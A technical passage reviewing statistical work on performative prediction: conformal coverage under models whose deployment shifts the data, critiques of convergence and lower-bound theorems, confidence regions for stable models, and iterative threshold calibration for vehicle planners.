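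Split conformal calibration requires only the largest change, over all thresholds, in the probability that a score falls below the threshold. The last column of the table uses this change, and at θ = 1.75 it is within half a point of the actual coverage. In practice, an operator must still assume something about scores under a model that nobody has deployed. One option is to measure how far the score distribution moved in past updates and assume that later updates will have no stronger effect per unit of change in the model.

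### Two algorithms

The theorem separates the problem into getting close to the stable model and then calibrating. Mahrous and Di Pietro give two algorithms that do this with a total budget of n outcomes. The model-free algorithm chooses from a finite list of candidate models:

1. Split the budget into T + 1 equal batches, where T is log n / log(1/L), rounded up.
2. Deploy the current model, collect a batch, and switch to whichever candidate has the lowest average loss on it. Do this T times.
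3. Deploy the final model and collect the last batch.
4. Calibrate the final model's prediction set on that batch.

With 10,000 outcomes and L = 0.5, this means 14 rounds of retraining and batches of 666 outcomes. At L = 0.9, it means 88 rounds and batches of 112.

According to the paper's theorem, the excess miscoverage at the stable point (the amount by which the miss rate exceeds α) shrinks like 1/((1 − L)^{3/2}√n), up to logarithmic factors. The exponent 3/2 has two sources. Sampling errors from earlier rounds carry over, which multiplies the error of a single round by up to 1/(1 − L). Slower convergence also requires more rounds, so each batch is smaller, which adds a factor of 1/(1 − L)^{1/2}. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) proves the carry-over bound in a more general setting with several models. If each round of retraining is off by at most η and exact retraining shrinks distances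 by a factor c below 1, the models end up within η/(1 − c) of the stable point.

The parametric algorithm is for models with numerical parameters and a smooth, strongly convex loss:

1. Split the budget into B + K + 1 equal batches.
2. Retrain for B rounds, so that the starting model no longer matters much.
3. Retrain for K more rounds and average the parameters of those K models.
4. Deploy the averaged model, collect the last batch and calibrate on it.

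Mahrous and Di Pietro set B and K to log n / log(1/ρ), rounded up. With 10,000 outcomes and ρ = 0.5, that gives 14 rounds of each kind and batches of 344. Averaging combines the information from K batches, whereas the last model depends mostly on the most recent few. Averaging therefore removes the extra factor of 1/(1 − L)^{1/2}, and they claim a rate of 1/((1 − ρ)√n), up to logarithmic factors.

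### Whether L below 1 is enough

Both rates depend on retraining that brings models closer to the stable one. For the model-free algorithm, Mahrous and Di Pietro say that L < 1 ensures this, but their assumptions do not imply it.

They assume that losses lie between 0 and 1 and that a model at distance d from the best one has an expected loss at least μd higher, for some μ > 0. Let f be the deployed model and g the best model for D(f). If this assumption holds on both D(f) and D(f*), then:

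1. On D(f), the stable model f* has a loss at least μ·d(g, f*) higher than g.
2. On D(f*), g has a loss at least μ·d(g, f*) higher than f*.
3. Moving from D(f) to D(f*) changes any model's expected loss by at most L·d(f, f*). The advantage of g over f* can therefore change by at most 2L·d(f, f*).
4. The advantage falls from at least μ·d(g, f*) to at most −μ·d(g, f*), so 2μ·d(g, f*) ≤ 2L·d(f, f*).

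Retraining therefore multiplies the distance by at most L/μ. If the assumption about μ holds on only one of the two distributions, the factor is 2L/μ. Losses can't exceed 1, so when the two most distant models are one unit apart, μ is at most 1 and can be much smaller. Convergence then requires L < μ, which is stricter than L < 1.

An example with three models and three possible outcomes shows that retraining can fail even at L = 0.1. Each model predicts the outcome that has the same number, the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, and any two models are one unit apart.

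| Deployed model | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Best model for these data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 40% | 30% | 2 |
| 2 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 1 |
| 3 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 3 |

Any two rows are 0.1 apart in total variation, so L is 0.1. The best model beats the others by 0.1, so μ is also 0.1 and L/μ is 1. Model 3 is stable, but retraining from model 1 alternates between models 1 and 2 forever.

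More data doesn't fix the coverage either. Suppose the target is 65% and the score under models 1 and 2 is 0 for the first two outcomes and 1 for the third. With a large sample, calibration gives the set {1, 2}, which covers 70% of outcomes under the deployed model but only 60% at the stable point. This five-point shortfall contradicts the theorem's claim that the excess miscoverage goes to zero as n grows.

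Mahrous and Di Pietro prove in their appendix that exact retraining selects f* once the current model is close enough to it. They assert without proof that, for models further away, the excess loss falls by a constant amount each round, but in the example it never falls.

The parametric algorithm's theorem uses ρ = Lβ/γ, with L measured in total variation, but the contraction result it cites from Perdomo and colleagues requires sensitivity in Wasserstein-1 distance. Suppose the outcome is 10 with probability 0.2θ and otherwise 0, where θ lies between 0 and 4, and the loss is squared error. Then L is 0.2 and β/γ is 1, so ρ is 0.2. But the mean outcome is 2θ, so retraining doubles θ each round until it reaches 4.

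An operator can avoid this mistake by measuring sensitivity in both distances, using Wasserstein-1 to check convergence and total variation to bound the loss of coverage. If all possible data points lie within a distance W of each other, the Wasserstein-1 sensitivity is at most WL. When only a 0-or-1 outcome changes, it is at most L, so the theorem's ρ is valid in that case. Mofakhami and colleagues also compare probability densities instead of distances between data points, and they need a bound M on the size of the loss gradient for the same reason. Their contraction factor is √(Cε)·M/γ, where ε is the sensitivity in χ² divergence and C limits how much deployment can thin out any part of the original population.

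### Why strong feedback needs more data

The factor 1/(1 − L)² comes from comparing two environments that look almost the same at every deployment but have very different stable points. The outcome is 0 or 1, there are no features, and refitting sets θ to the frequency of 1s. The probability of a 1 is a + Lθ in the low environment and a + h + Lθ in the high environment.

The two probabilities differ by h for any θ the operator deploys. Setting θ equal to the probability of a 1 gives the stable points a/(1 − L) and (a + h)/(1 − L). These differ by h/(1 − L) because a probability that is higher by h raises the refitted θ by h, which raises the next probability by another Lh, the one after that by another L²h, and so on.

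Suppose the stable probability of outcome 1 is 88.5% in the low environment and 91.5% in the high one, and the target coverage is 90%. The set {1} is then valid only in the high environment. To tell the environments apart, the operator needs a standard error no larger than about h.

| L | Difference h at any one deployment | Outcomes needed for a standard error of h |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 points | 100 |
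| 0.5 | 1.5 points | 400 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 points | 10,000 |

At L = 0.5, only half the difference between the stable points appears in the data, so the operator needs four times as many outcomes to halve the standard error as well. At L = 0.9, only a tenth of the difference appears, so the operator needs 100 times as many. If the rate claimed for the model-free algorithm held, the operator would need 8 times as many outcomes at L = 0.5 and 1,000 times as many at L = 0.9.

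The published lower bound on worst-case excess miscoverage is about 1/((1 − L)√n) for any informative method. Its proof uses these two environments but lets θ range from 0 to 1. At L = 0.9, deploying θ = 1 makes the outcome a 1 about 99% of the time. Such data have little noise, so the operator can detect h from fewer outcomes than the table suggests. As L approaches 1, the number of outcomes provably needed therefore grows only as about 1/(1 − L), not 1/(1 − L)². Restricting θ to a range such as 0.85 to 0.95 keeps the outcomes noisy and restores the 1/(1 − L)² growth.

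The theorem's rule for excluding useless answers is harder to repair. Reporting {0, 1} every time would achieve full coverage, so Mahrous and Di Pietro consider only methods that rule out an outcome with some minimum probability in every environment. If that minimum is 10% or less, a method can satisfy the rule by reporting {1} at random a tenth of the time and {0, 1} otherwise. This method misses at most 10% of outcomes in any environment, so its excess miscoverage is zero and the lower bound fails.

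The proof assumes that an informative method reports a single outcome every time. Under that stricter rule, no algorithm can match the stated rate, because the worst-case excess miscoverage never goes to zero. For example, if the outcome is always a fair coin flip, a method that reports one outcome is wrong half the time, no matter how much data it has. The comparison of the two environments proves only the narrower result that an operator needs about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data to tell whether a small set will still be safe at the stable point.

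Cutler, Díaz and Drusvyatskiy (2022) give better evidence for the square in *Stochastic Approximation with Decision-Dependent Distributions*. They study how precisely any method can locate the stable model when small changes to the environment are possible. For normal outcomes with variance 1 and mean a + bθ, the lowest achievable variance in large samples is 1/((1 − b)²n). A simple method achieves this by taking one small gradient step per outcome and averaging the resulting models.

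The amount of data the operator needs depends on the sign of b. At b = 0.5, the operator needs four times as much data as without feedback. At b = −0.5, the outcome moves against the forecast, and the operator needs only 0.44 times as much. L is the same in both cases, so multiplying the sample size by 1/(1 − L)², as Mahrous and Di Pietro advise, can require far more data than necessary. An operator who only needs coverage under the current model doesn't need the multiplier.

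### What is impossible when L is at least 1

The impossibility proof also uses a 0-or-1 outcome with no features. In the rising environment, the probability of a 1 is θ + h, capped at 1 − h. In the falling environment it is θ − h, but never less than h. Both have L = 1, so they also count as environments with any larger L. The argument runs as follows:

1. In the rising environment, the outcome is always slightly more likely to be 1 than the model predicts, so retraining raises θ until it reaches the cap. The only stable point is 1 − h. In the falling environment it is h.
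2. At any deployment, the two probabilities differ by at most 2h. If h is a small enough multiple of 1/n, no method can reliably tell the environments apart from n outcomes, however it chooses its deployments.
3. At the stable points, {1} is valid only in the rising environment and {0} only in the falling one.
4. A method that always names a single outcome must therefore fail in at least one environment. The only safe answer is {0, 1}.

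Step 4 needs the word "always", because reporting {1} only a tenth of the time would again give at least 90% coverage in both environments.

With n = 10,000 and h = 0.5/n, as in the paper's simulation, an operator who deploys θ = 0.5 sees a 1 with probability 50.005% or 49.995%. The operator observes one outcome per round. Each exact retraining moves θ by 0.00005, so the stable point is almost 10,000 rounds away. A bank that retrains yearly would never see the distribution this guarantee concerns, but fresh calibration would cover its actual outcomes at every step.

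Mahrous and Di Pietro conclude that more data can't help when L is at least 1. Their conclusion holds only because their proof uses a smaller h for a larger sample. If h is fixed at 0.01, the probabilities at θ = 0.5 are 51% and 49%, and 10,000 outcomes are enough to distinguish them. An operator who knows that these are the only two possibilities can predict where retraining will end.

The theorem describes the worst case among all environments with a given L, and many environments with a large L cause no difficulty. Suppose a loan changes the probability of repayment by five percentage points and applicants' scores have a density of up to 40 near the cutoff. The bank's L is then 2 by the earlier formula. But changing the cutoff can't move the distribution by more than 0.05, so an interval calibrated at 95% under one cutoff has at least 90% coverage under every other, including a stable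 one.

For normal outcomes with mean −3θ and variance 1, L is about 1.2. As shown earlier, small gradient steps still converge to the stable model θ = 0, where an interval of ±1.645 covers 90% of outcomes.

When a model has several parameters, a single number for sensitivity can also overstate the risk that retraining won't converge. Suppose retraining sets a first parameter to twice the current value of a second, and the second to a tenth of the current value of the first. One round can double an error, but two rounds multiply it by 0.2. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) proves that linear retraining with finitely many parameters converges from every starting point if and only if all eigenvalues of the retraining matrix have magnitude less than 1.

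The impossibility result is consistent with Perdomo's proof that calibrated forecasts exist under any feedback. A 50% forecast can be perfectly calibrated, but a 90% prediction set based on it must include both outcomes.

### The simulations

Mahrous and Di Pietro tested the predicted data cost with normal outcomes of mean 0.3 + Lθ, running the parametric algorithm 2,000 times for each setting. (L here is the slope of the mean, not the sensitivity in total variation.) They recorded n*, the smallest sample size at which the excess miscoverage fell below two percentage points. For slopes from 0 to 0.7, the results were close to

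n* ≈ 107/(1 − L)² + 97,

with an R² of 0.948.

| L | 1/(1 − L)² | n* from the fitted line | Multiple of n* at L = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 204 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 525 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 11.1 | 1,286 | 6.3 |
| 0.9 (extrapolated) | 100 | 10,797 | 53 |

The constant 97 makes the multiples smaller than the theory's headline figures. The increase may also have a different cause than the theory gives. At L = 0.7, the schedule from the proof divides a budget of 1,286 outcomes into 43 batches, which leaves 29 outcomes for calibration. Coverage varies by about five percentage points between calibration samples of that size. The remaining distance from the stable point should lower coverage by only a few tenths of a percentage point, because a centred interval loses little coverage when the mean shifts slightly. Most of the measured excess is therefore probably calibration noise, which grows with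 L because the algorithm divides the same budget into more batches.

A separate simulation tested the transfer theorem by placing the deployed model at chosen distances from the stable one and calibrating on 2,000 outcomes. Coverage stayed above 1 − α − Lδ wherever Lδ was at most 0.3, and models with the same Lδ had coverage within three percentage points of each other. The bound was far from tight, guaranteeing 60% coverage at L = 0.3 and δ = 1, where a direct calculation gives 84%.

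Mahrous and Di Pietro also simulated the low and high environments, with h = 0.5/√n. They multiplied the worse of the two excess miscoverages by (1 − L)√n, which should give a constant if the predicted rate is right. The product stayed between 0.13 and 0.35 for L above 0. At L = 0.9, the algorithm had not converged with 1,000 outcomes or fewer, but it followed the predicted rate with 5,000 or more.

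The model-free algorithm's excess miscoverage fell roughly as 1/√n, with little difference between 10, 50 and 200 candidate models. The algorithm ended on exactly the right candidate in at most 51% of runs, and in as few as 2.5% with 200 candidates, L = 0.5 and 200 outcomes. Coverage still improved with more data because a neighbouring candidate was usually close enough.

To illustrate the divide at L = 1, the paper's simulation varies L from 0.7 to 1.2, with 300,000 outcomes per run. As L approaches 1 from below, the algorithm keeps its coverage only by reporting {0, 1} more and more often. But in one of the two environments tested, the stable probability of a 1 is 15% at L = 0.9 and 55% at L = 0.98. No single outcome reaches a probability of 90% at either value, so {0, 1} is the correct answer even for an operator with unlimited data. The simulation therefore doesn't show that the stable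 point has become too hard to learn.

Another simulation used the rising and falling environments at L = 1. A run counted as a failure if the algorithm reported {0, 1} or had less than 90% coverage. All runs failed with 100 outcomes, about 74% with 500, 89% with 1,000, and all with 5,000 or more. Mahrous and Di Pietro attribute the lower failure rates at 500 and 1,000 to the environments being easier to tell apart when there are few outcomes, but this doesn't explain why every run failed at 100. Splitting 100 outcomes into many batches may have left fewer than the nine that a 90% set needs for calibration.

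In the credit-scoring study, the parametric algorithm kept coverage near 90% when intervals calibrated on the original records fell short. The study didn't include a model trained once on the original records and then calibrated on fresh outcomes. That model would also have at least 90% coverage while deployed, and comparing its intervals with the algorithm's would show whether retraining to the stable point makes them narrower or wider.

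## Confidence regions for the stable model

An operator who keeps retraining is uncertain about the next outcome, because outcomes vary even under a fixed model, and about which model is stable, because each sample is finite. In the earlier example with normal outcomes, the mean is 1 + θ/2 and the stable model is θ = 2. A 90% interval for the next outcome has a half-width of 1.645, however much data the operator collects. But with 10,000 outcomes per round, a 95% confidence interval for the stable θ eventually has a half-width of about 0.02.

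Li, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistical Inference under Performativity* that θ is often itself a policy, such as a tax rate or a credit-score cutoff. Someone who has to defend that policy needs to know how precisely the data determine it.

### How errors pass from one round to the next

An ordinary standard error takes the distribution behind the sample as given. Under retraining, that distribution depends on the previous estimate, which has an error of its own. Let θ̂ₜ be the model fitted in round t, and let θₜ be the model that retraining on unlimited data would have reached from the same start. In the normal example, θ̂ₜ₊₁ is the average of n outcomes with mean 1 + θ̂ₜ/2, so

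θ̂ₜ₊₁ − θₜ₊₁ = ½(θ̂ₜ − θₜ) + new sampling error.

Let the variance of θ̂ₜ be Vₜ/n. Each round multiplies the previous error by the slope, ½, and adds new sampling error with variance 1/n, so Vₜ₊₁ = Vₜ/4 + 1. Starting from a fixed θ₀, V is 1, then 1.25, then 1.3125, and it approaches 4/3. The ordinary standard error uses V = 1 in every round, so after a few rounds its 95% interval contains θₜ only 91% of the time. If the slope were 0.9, V would approach 5.3 and coverage would fall to 61%.

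Li and colleagues proved the general version, a central limit theorem for repeated retraining. For a fixed number of rounds and a growing n, √n(θ̂ₜ − θₜ) approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance Vₜ, where

Vₜ₊₁ = JₜVₜJₜᵀ + Σₜ.

Here Σₜ is the usual covariance of a model fitted to one sample, and Jₜ is the derivative of the next model G(θ) with respect to the deployed model θ, taken at θₜ.

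*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (Gao, Wen and colleagues, 2026) extends the 2025 paper of the same main title, which it describes as its preliminary version. The 2026 paper adds repeated gradient descent and an application to language models, and its central limit theorem no longer requires ρ < 1. For example, when the mean outcome is 1 + 2θ, retraining diverges and V grows from 1 to 5 to 21, but the operator can still give a valid interval for θₜ. Both papers require a smooth, strongly convex loss and a distribution that changes smoothly with θ, which excludes jumps at cutoffs.

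### Estimating the slope of retraining

The current sample is enough to estimate Σₜ. The slope is harder, because it depends on how the distribution would change under a different θ, and every outcome in the sample comes from the same θ. Let s(Z,θ) be the score, the derivative of the log density of Z with respect to the deployed θ, and let H be the average curvature of the loss. Then

J = −H⁻¹ E[∇ℓ(Z;G(θ)) s(Z,θ)ᵀ].

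In the normal example, the score is (Y − G(θ))/2, the gradient of the loss is −2(Y − G(θ)), and H is 2. The formula gives half the variance of Y, or ½, which is the correct value.

Li and colleagues estimate the score by also deploying slightly altered policies, one for each parameter. A seller could do this by charging slightly different prices in different local markets. Even with one parameter, this takes a lot of data. Suppose the operator deploys θ and θ + 0.1, collects 10,000 outcomes under each, and divides the difference between the two averages by 0.1. The resulting slope estimate has a standard error of 0.14. A larger change in θ reduces the standard error, but the slope may vary over the wider range.

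Gao and colleagues bound the error of their estimator, which fits a model of the score to the original and altered samples. With k outcomes from each policy and the best choice of step, the bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/k^(1/8), so halving the bound takes 256 times as much data. The actual error may be much smaller.

When the policy works only through random actions with known probabilities, as in a loan lottery, the operator can calculate the score from the recorded actions without needing altered policies. Zhang, Hou and Zhang (2026), in *Unified Inference Framework for Single and Multi-Player Performative Prediction*, instead fit a parametric model of the whole distribution map and derive the slope from it. Their variance estimate is consistent if the chosen parametric family contains the true map. Their theorem also covers several banks whose models affect each other's applicants.

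### From the current model to the stable one

The region for θₜ may still miss the stable model, because even exact retraining leaves some distance to it after t rounds. If ρ < 1 and the starting distance is at most B, the remaining distance is at most Bρᵗ. Li and colleagues therefore enlarge the region by such a bound in every direction. In large samples, the enlarged region contains the stable model with at least the stated probability.

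The table applies this to the normal example with ρ = ½, θ₀ = 0, B = 2 and 10,000 outcomes per round.

| Round | θₜ | Vₜ | Sampling half-width (95%) | Bias bound | Total half-width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.020 | 1 | 1.020 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.022 | 0.5 | 0.522 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.328 | 0.023 | 0.125 | 0.148 |
| 6 | 1.969 | 1.333 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.054 |
| 7 | 1.984 | 1.333 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.038 |
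| 10 | 1.998 | 1.333 | 0.023 | 0.002 | 0.025 |

With 10,000 outcomes per round, sampling error exceeds the bias from round 7 on. With 100 outcomes it does so from round 4, and with a million from round 10, since quadrupling the data adds one round. If ρ were 0.9, with 10,000 outcomes per round and the starting distance still 2, sampling error would not exceed the bias until round 37.

The bias still matters at round 7. The enlarged interval contains the stable θ 97.5% of the time, but without the enlargement it would do so only 73% of the time. By round 10, coverage is 94.7% even without the enlargement.

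The interval also bounds the distance from θ̂ₜ to the stable model, which a guarantee of equilibrium coverage requires. At round 7 the operator can be at least 95% confident that θ̂ₜ is within 0.038 of the stable model. With L at about 0.2, moving to the stable model would then lower the coverage of a freshly calibrated interval by less than 0.8 percentage points.

To find B, Gao and colleagues divide the largest possible gradient of the loss at θ₀ by γ. This fails for normal outcomes because the gradient then has no upper limit. The first update gives another bound. If exact retraining first moves θ by s, the starting distance is at most s/(1 − ρ), which here is 1/(1 − ½) = 2. With a finite sample, s needs a margin for error.

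The bound ρ is harder to obtain because it must hold for every pair of models, whereas an estimate of J describes only models close to those already deployed. Gao and colleagues derived ρ in their simulations from the known distribution map or from known limits on its response, but a bank would have to assume a value.

An operator willing to assume a value for ρ can avoid estimating J by accepting a wider interval. Once θ̂ₜ is in use, the ordinary standard error is correct for G(θ̂ₜ), the model that unlimited data from this deployment would give. Let c be the ordinary 95% half-width and s the size of the latest update. In large samples, the stable model is then within (c + ρs)/(1 − ρ) of the new model with at least 95% probability. In the example, c is 0.0196 and s is typically about 0.01 once retraining settles. The resulting half-width is about 0.05, roughly twice that of the best interval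 in the table. This method does not require altering policies or bounding the starting distance.

As the sample grows, these regions shrink much faster than the error bound in the original guarantee from Perdomo and colleagues. With ten features and one outcome, halving that bound takes 2,048 times as much data, compared with four times for the sampling error here. But the original guarantee holds for finite samples, while these regions rely on the central limit theorem, a large-sample approximation.

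### Averaging many small updates

Cutler and colleagues proved an earlier central limit theorem for their method of averaging the models from many small gradient steps. After N steps, the average has covariance W⁻¹ΣW⁻ᵀ/N, where Σ is now the covariance of the loss gradient at the stable point. The matrix W measures how the expected gradient changes with θ. It is the sum of a static part, from changing the model on fixed data, and a dynamic part, from the data shifting in response to the model. In the normal example, these parts are 2 and −1, so W is 1. The gradient has variance 4, so the average has variance 4/N.

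With several parameters, feedback can make some combinations much harder to estimate than others. In one of their examples, each of two parameters predicts an outcome whose mean is b times the other parameter. At b = 0.9, the confidence region is an ellipse 19 times as long as it is wide. It is longest in the direction where both parameters increase together, because increasing either one raises the other's mean outcome.

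Cutler and colleagues acknowledge that each step requires a new deployment and time for the population to adapt. Collecting m outcomes per step divides the variance by m, but the theorem still requires many steps. Gao and colleagues note that the earlier work gives no way to estimate the covariance from data.

Retraining in large batches needs fewer deployments, but the final model makes poor use of earlier rounds. In the normal example, averaging the last 12 models after retraining has settled would cut the standard error by slightly more than half. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' proof that the latest retrained model is the most precise large-sample estimate of θₜ, because their result applies while θₜ₋₁ still differs from the stable model and each round gives information about a different point.

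Repeated gradient descent has a similar effect, because a small step combines the new sample with earlier ones. With a step size of 0.1 and 10,000 outcomes per round, the standard error in the normal example is 2.5 times smaller than under full retraining. But the bias falls by only 10% each round, so sampling error first exceeds it in round 52, compared with round 7 under full retraining.

### Simulated tests and a self-evolving router

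Gao and colleagues tested how often nominal 95% regions contained the stable model, repeating each setting 10,000 times. In their lending simulation, a change in the model makes low-risk borrowers leave, which raises the share of high-risk ones. The school simulation uses a fitted model of outcomes and synthetic student profiles, made by copying real profiles and slightly altering their school-level data. In this simulation, students with low predicted achievement have a higher chance of receiving support. The last two columns show results for regions enlarged to account for bias.

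| Simulation | Size of J | One round, ordinary standard error | Many rounds, ordinary standard error | Many rounds, with inherited error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, weak feedback | 0.008 | 82.0% | 95.2% | 95.2% |
| Lending, strong feedback | 0.572 | 4.4% | 92.1% | 96.6% |
| School support | 0.131 | 80.4% | 96.4% | 96.6% |
| Language-model router | 0.066 | 84.9% | 98.6% | 98.6% |

Stopping after one round was a larger mistake than ignoring inherited error in every setting. Inherited error mattered only under strong feedback, where including it widened the interval for the stable model from 0.013 to 0.015. The enlargement partly hides the low coverage of intervals based on the ordinary standard error, which covered θₜ itself only 88.8% of the time. This matches the variance formula, which gives about 89% coverage for a constant slope of 0.572.

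The strong-feedback test used a score model that contained the exact answer, which no real operator would have. With a polynomial score model, coverage of θₜ fell from 94.7% to 93.2%. Raising the number of extra outcomes per policy from 1,000 to 100,000 did not improve coverage. The polynomial still did much better than ignoring inherited error.

In the router experiment, the system creates its own training labels. A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answers questions in a fast or a slow mode, and a router with five parameters sets the probability of each. For every question, the router picks a mode five times, and each of the five answers is scored by correctness minus a small penalty for length. The mode that produced the best answer, "fast" or "slow", becomes the question's label. Retraining on these labels changes how often the router picks each mode, which changes the next labels.

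On 19,254 maths and common-sense questions, the stable router chose the slow mode 53% of the time, up from 50% at the start. The average score rose from 0.483 to 0.500, with almost all the gain on maths. The theoretical contraction factor was 0.85, so Gao and colleagues ran 55 rounds to bring the bias bound below 0.001. If the slope were 0.066 everywhere, four rounds would have been enough.

The language model stayed frozen, so the result applies to a small router with a strongly convex loss and doesn't extend to systems that retrain the language model on its own output.

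### Adding predictions for unlabelled cases

Outcomes can be scarce even when features are plentiful, for instance when few people answer a survey about a new policy. Prediction-powered inference uses a separate model to predict the missing outcomes. In each round, Li and colleagues choose θ to minimize

labelled loss + λ(loss on predictions for N unlabelled cases − loss on predictions for the n labelled cases).

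The two terms in the bracket have the same expected value, so poor predictions don't bias the result. This equality requires the unlabelled cases to come from the population under the current policy. The weight λ lies between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses it from the data to minimize the estimated variance. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary retraining.

Suppose the cases in the normal example also had features, and predictions based on them had correlation R with the outcomes. The best weight would multiply each round's sampling variance by 1 − R²/(1 + n/N). The inherited variance would shrink by the same factor once every round used the method. With ten unlabelled cases per labelled one, the interval for θₜ would be about 35% narrower if R = 0.8 and about 2% narrower if R = 0.2.

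Li and colleagues tested the method on a simulated regression with 2,000 unlabelled cases and two to four rounds of retraining. Coverage approached 90% as the labelled sample grew, whether λ was 0, 1 or chosen from the data, and the λ chosen from the data gave the narrowest regions. The conditions were favourable, since the predictions came from a model with the true coefficients, plus random noise that made them too low by only 0.2 on average, and the feedback was very weak, with ε at about 0.02.

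In the lending simulation with weak feedback, Gao and colleagues used a much cruder predictor, which predicted default for every borrower with a risk score of at least 0.6. The average weight chosen from the data rose from 0.11 with one unlabelled case per labelled case to 0.21 with twenty, both close to the best possible values. But the predictions were only weakly related to actual defaults, so for the distributions in this simulation, the variance formula implies that even twenty unlabelled cases per labelled case make the interval only about 2% narrower.

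## When the interval itself changes behaviour

A self-driving car predicts where a pedestrian will be in one second and stays at least q metres from that spot, where q is a calibrated bound on the prediction error. If calibration raises q, the car brakes earlier and pedestrians react, which changes the errors that q is supposed to bound. Freezing the policy and calibrating on fresh data is enough when outcomes respond only to the policy, but here they also respond to q. The operator calibrates on errors collected under the old q, then deploys a new q that changes them again.

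### Thresholds that meet their own target

Keep the predictor fixed, let D(q) be the distribution that results from deploying threshold q, and let T(q) be the 1−α quantile of the scores under D(q). The interval has the promised coverage while in use if q is at least T(q). At a fixed point,

q = T(q),

recalibration returns the same threshold, and the interval is no wider than it needs to be.

In the table, the car's errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, and the target is 90%. In the first case, pedestrians become less predictable when the car gives them more room, with T(q) = 1 + q/2. In the second, they become more predictable, with T(q) = 3 − q/2. Both cases have their fixed point at q = 2 and start from data collected at q = 0.

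| Round | q, errors grow with q | Coverage in use | q, errors shrink with q | Coverage in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 72.7% | 3 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 1.5 | 84.1% | 1.5 | 72.7% |
| 3 | 1.75 | 87.5% | 2.25 | 95.2% |
| 4 | 1.875 | 88.9% | 1.875 | 86.5% |
| Limit | 2 | 90% | 2 | 90% |

In the first case, coverage is too low in every round, even though each calibration uses unlimited fresh data. In the second, the threshold alternates between too wide and too narrow.

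The earlier bound for stale data implies that changing the threshold from q to q′ after calibration lowers coverage by at most L|q′ − q|, where L now bounds how far the data distribution shifts, in total variation, per unit change in the threshold. An operator can also allow for the shift in advance by widening the interval before each policy update, as *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) does.

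The operator can also check coverage without assuming anything about how people respond, by freezing both the predictor and q, running new episodes and counting the misses. With at most 12 misses in 200 independent episodes, the operator can be 95% confident that coverage at this q is at least 90%. Counting misses leaves q unchanged, so the test data come from the distribution that this q produces. If q fails the test, the operator has to choose another value and test it on new episodes, with a stricter standard to allow for repeated attempts.

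### Iterative calibration with reacting agents

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, look for the fixed point by repeated calibration. Their vehicle uses model predictive control, which plans several moves ahead and replans at every step. The plan must keep a set distance from the forecast positions of the other vehicles, with a separate threshold for each of ten forecast steps. The loop is:

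1. Deploy the planner with the current thresholds, starting from zero.
2. Collect K episodes. For each episode and forecast step, record the largest prediction error.
3. Rank these errors across episodes and take the usual conformal quantile, q̂.
4. Replace q with (1 − η)q + ηq̂, where η lies between 0 and 1, and repeat until the thresholds barely change.

The guarantee applies to each forecast step separately, so the chance of a miss at at least one step can be up to ten times the nominal miss rate.

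The convergence proof uses two constants, L_MPC and L_CP. Changing the threshold by r moves the distribution by at most L_MPC·r in Wasserstein-1 distance, and moving the distribution by w changes the quantile by at most L_CP·w. One round therefore multiplies the distance between two thresholds by at most L_MPC·L_CP. If this product is below 1, repeated calibration converges to a unique fixed point. L_MPC corresponds to ε in retraining, and L_CP corresponds to β/γ.

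Smoothing, like taking small gradient steps in retraining, helps only against overshooting. If T has slope b, each smoothed round multiplies the distance to the fixed point by 1 − η + ηb. The rounds therefore converge for small enough η when b is below 1, but for no η when b is above 1.

Binny and Dixit tested the method on simulated vehicles crossing a circle, with 200 test runs per method. In the two-agent test, only one vehicle used calibrated thresholds, and the target miss rate was 15%. In the three-agent test, all three did, and the target was 10%. A run succeeded if the vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collided.

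| Method | Misses, two agents | Success, two agents | Misses, three agents | Success, three agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thresholds | – | 57.0% | – | 24.5% |
| One calibration, 1,000 episodes | 0.3% | 90.5% | 40.4% | 88.5% |
| Four calibrations, 250 episodes each | 12.4% | 96.5% | 11.0% | 87.5% |
| Four calibrations, predictor retrained each time | 4.1% | 97.0% | 7.1% | 97.0% |

The single calibration produced thresholds that were far too wide with two agents, where the vehicles sometimes blocked each other, and far too narrow with three. These are the two kinds of response in the pedestrian example, and an operator who has calibrated only once can't tell which one applies.

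Repeated calibration brought the miss rate close to the target in both tests. But in the three-agent test, it improved the success rate only when the predictor was also retrained, and vehicles strayed further from their reference paths (1.04 on average, compared with 0.65 after a single calibration). Binny and Dixit's reported improvement of up to 9.6% is a relative increase, from 88.5% to 97%.

The three-agent thresholds also did not settle. They met the stopping rule after about four rounds, but began to swing again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds without retraining the predictor. The swings were larger with less smoothing, which suggests overshooting. The miss count on new episodes is therefore better evidence for the final thresholds than the stopping rule or the theorem.

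### Quantiles can jump

Binny and Dixit argue that L_CP is at most 1 under mild assumptions. They cite Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025). *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* considers a shift in which every score moves by at most e, and then a share r of the scores can move anywhere. The worst possible 1−α quantile after the shift is the old 1−α+r quantile plus e. If r is zero, the quantile moves by at most e, which would give the bound of 1.

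Wasserstein-1 distance doesn't keep r at zero, though. It limits only the average movement, so a few scores can move a long way. Suppose the prediction error is 0.5 metres for the 90.5% of pedestrians who keep walking and 3 metres for the 9.5% who turn back. If one pedestrian in a hundred switches from walking on to turning back, the Wasserstein-1 distance is 0.025 metres. But the share with small errors falls to 89.5%, so the 90% quantile rises from 0.5 to 3 metres. That 2.5 metre increase is a hundred times the Wasserstein-1 distance.

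The problem remains even when scores are spread smoothly. If their density near the quantile is m, a shift of size w can move the quantile by about √(2w/m). At m = 0.1 per metre, a shift of 0.01 metres can move it by 0.45 metres, and a shift of 0.0001 metres can still move it by 0.045 metres. The ratio of the quantile's movement to the shift grows without limit as the shift shrinks, so no finite L_CP holds for all distributions.

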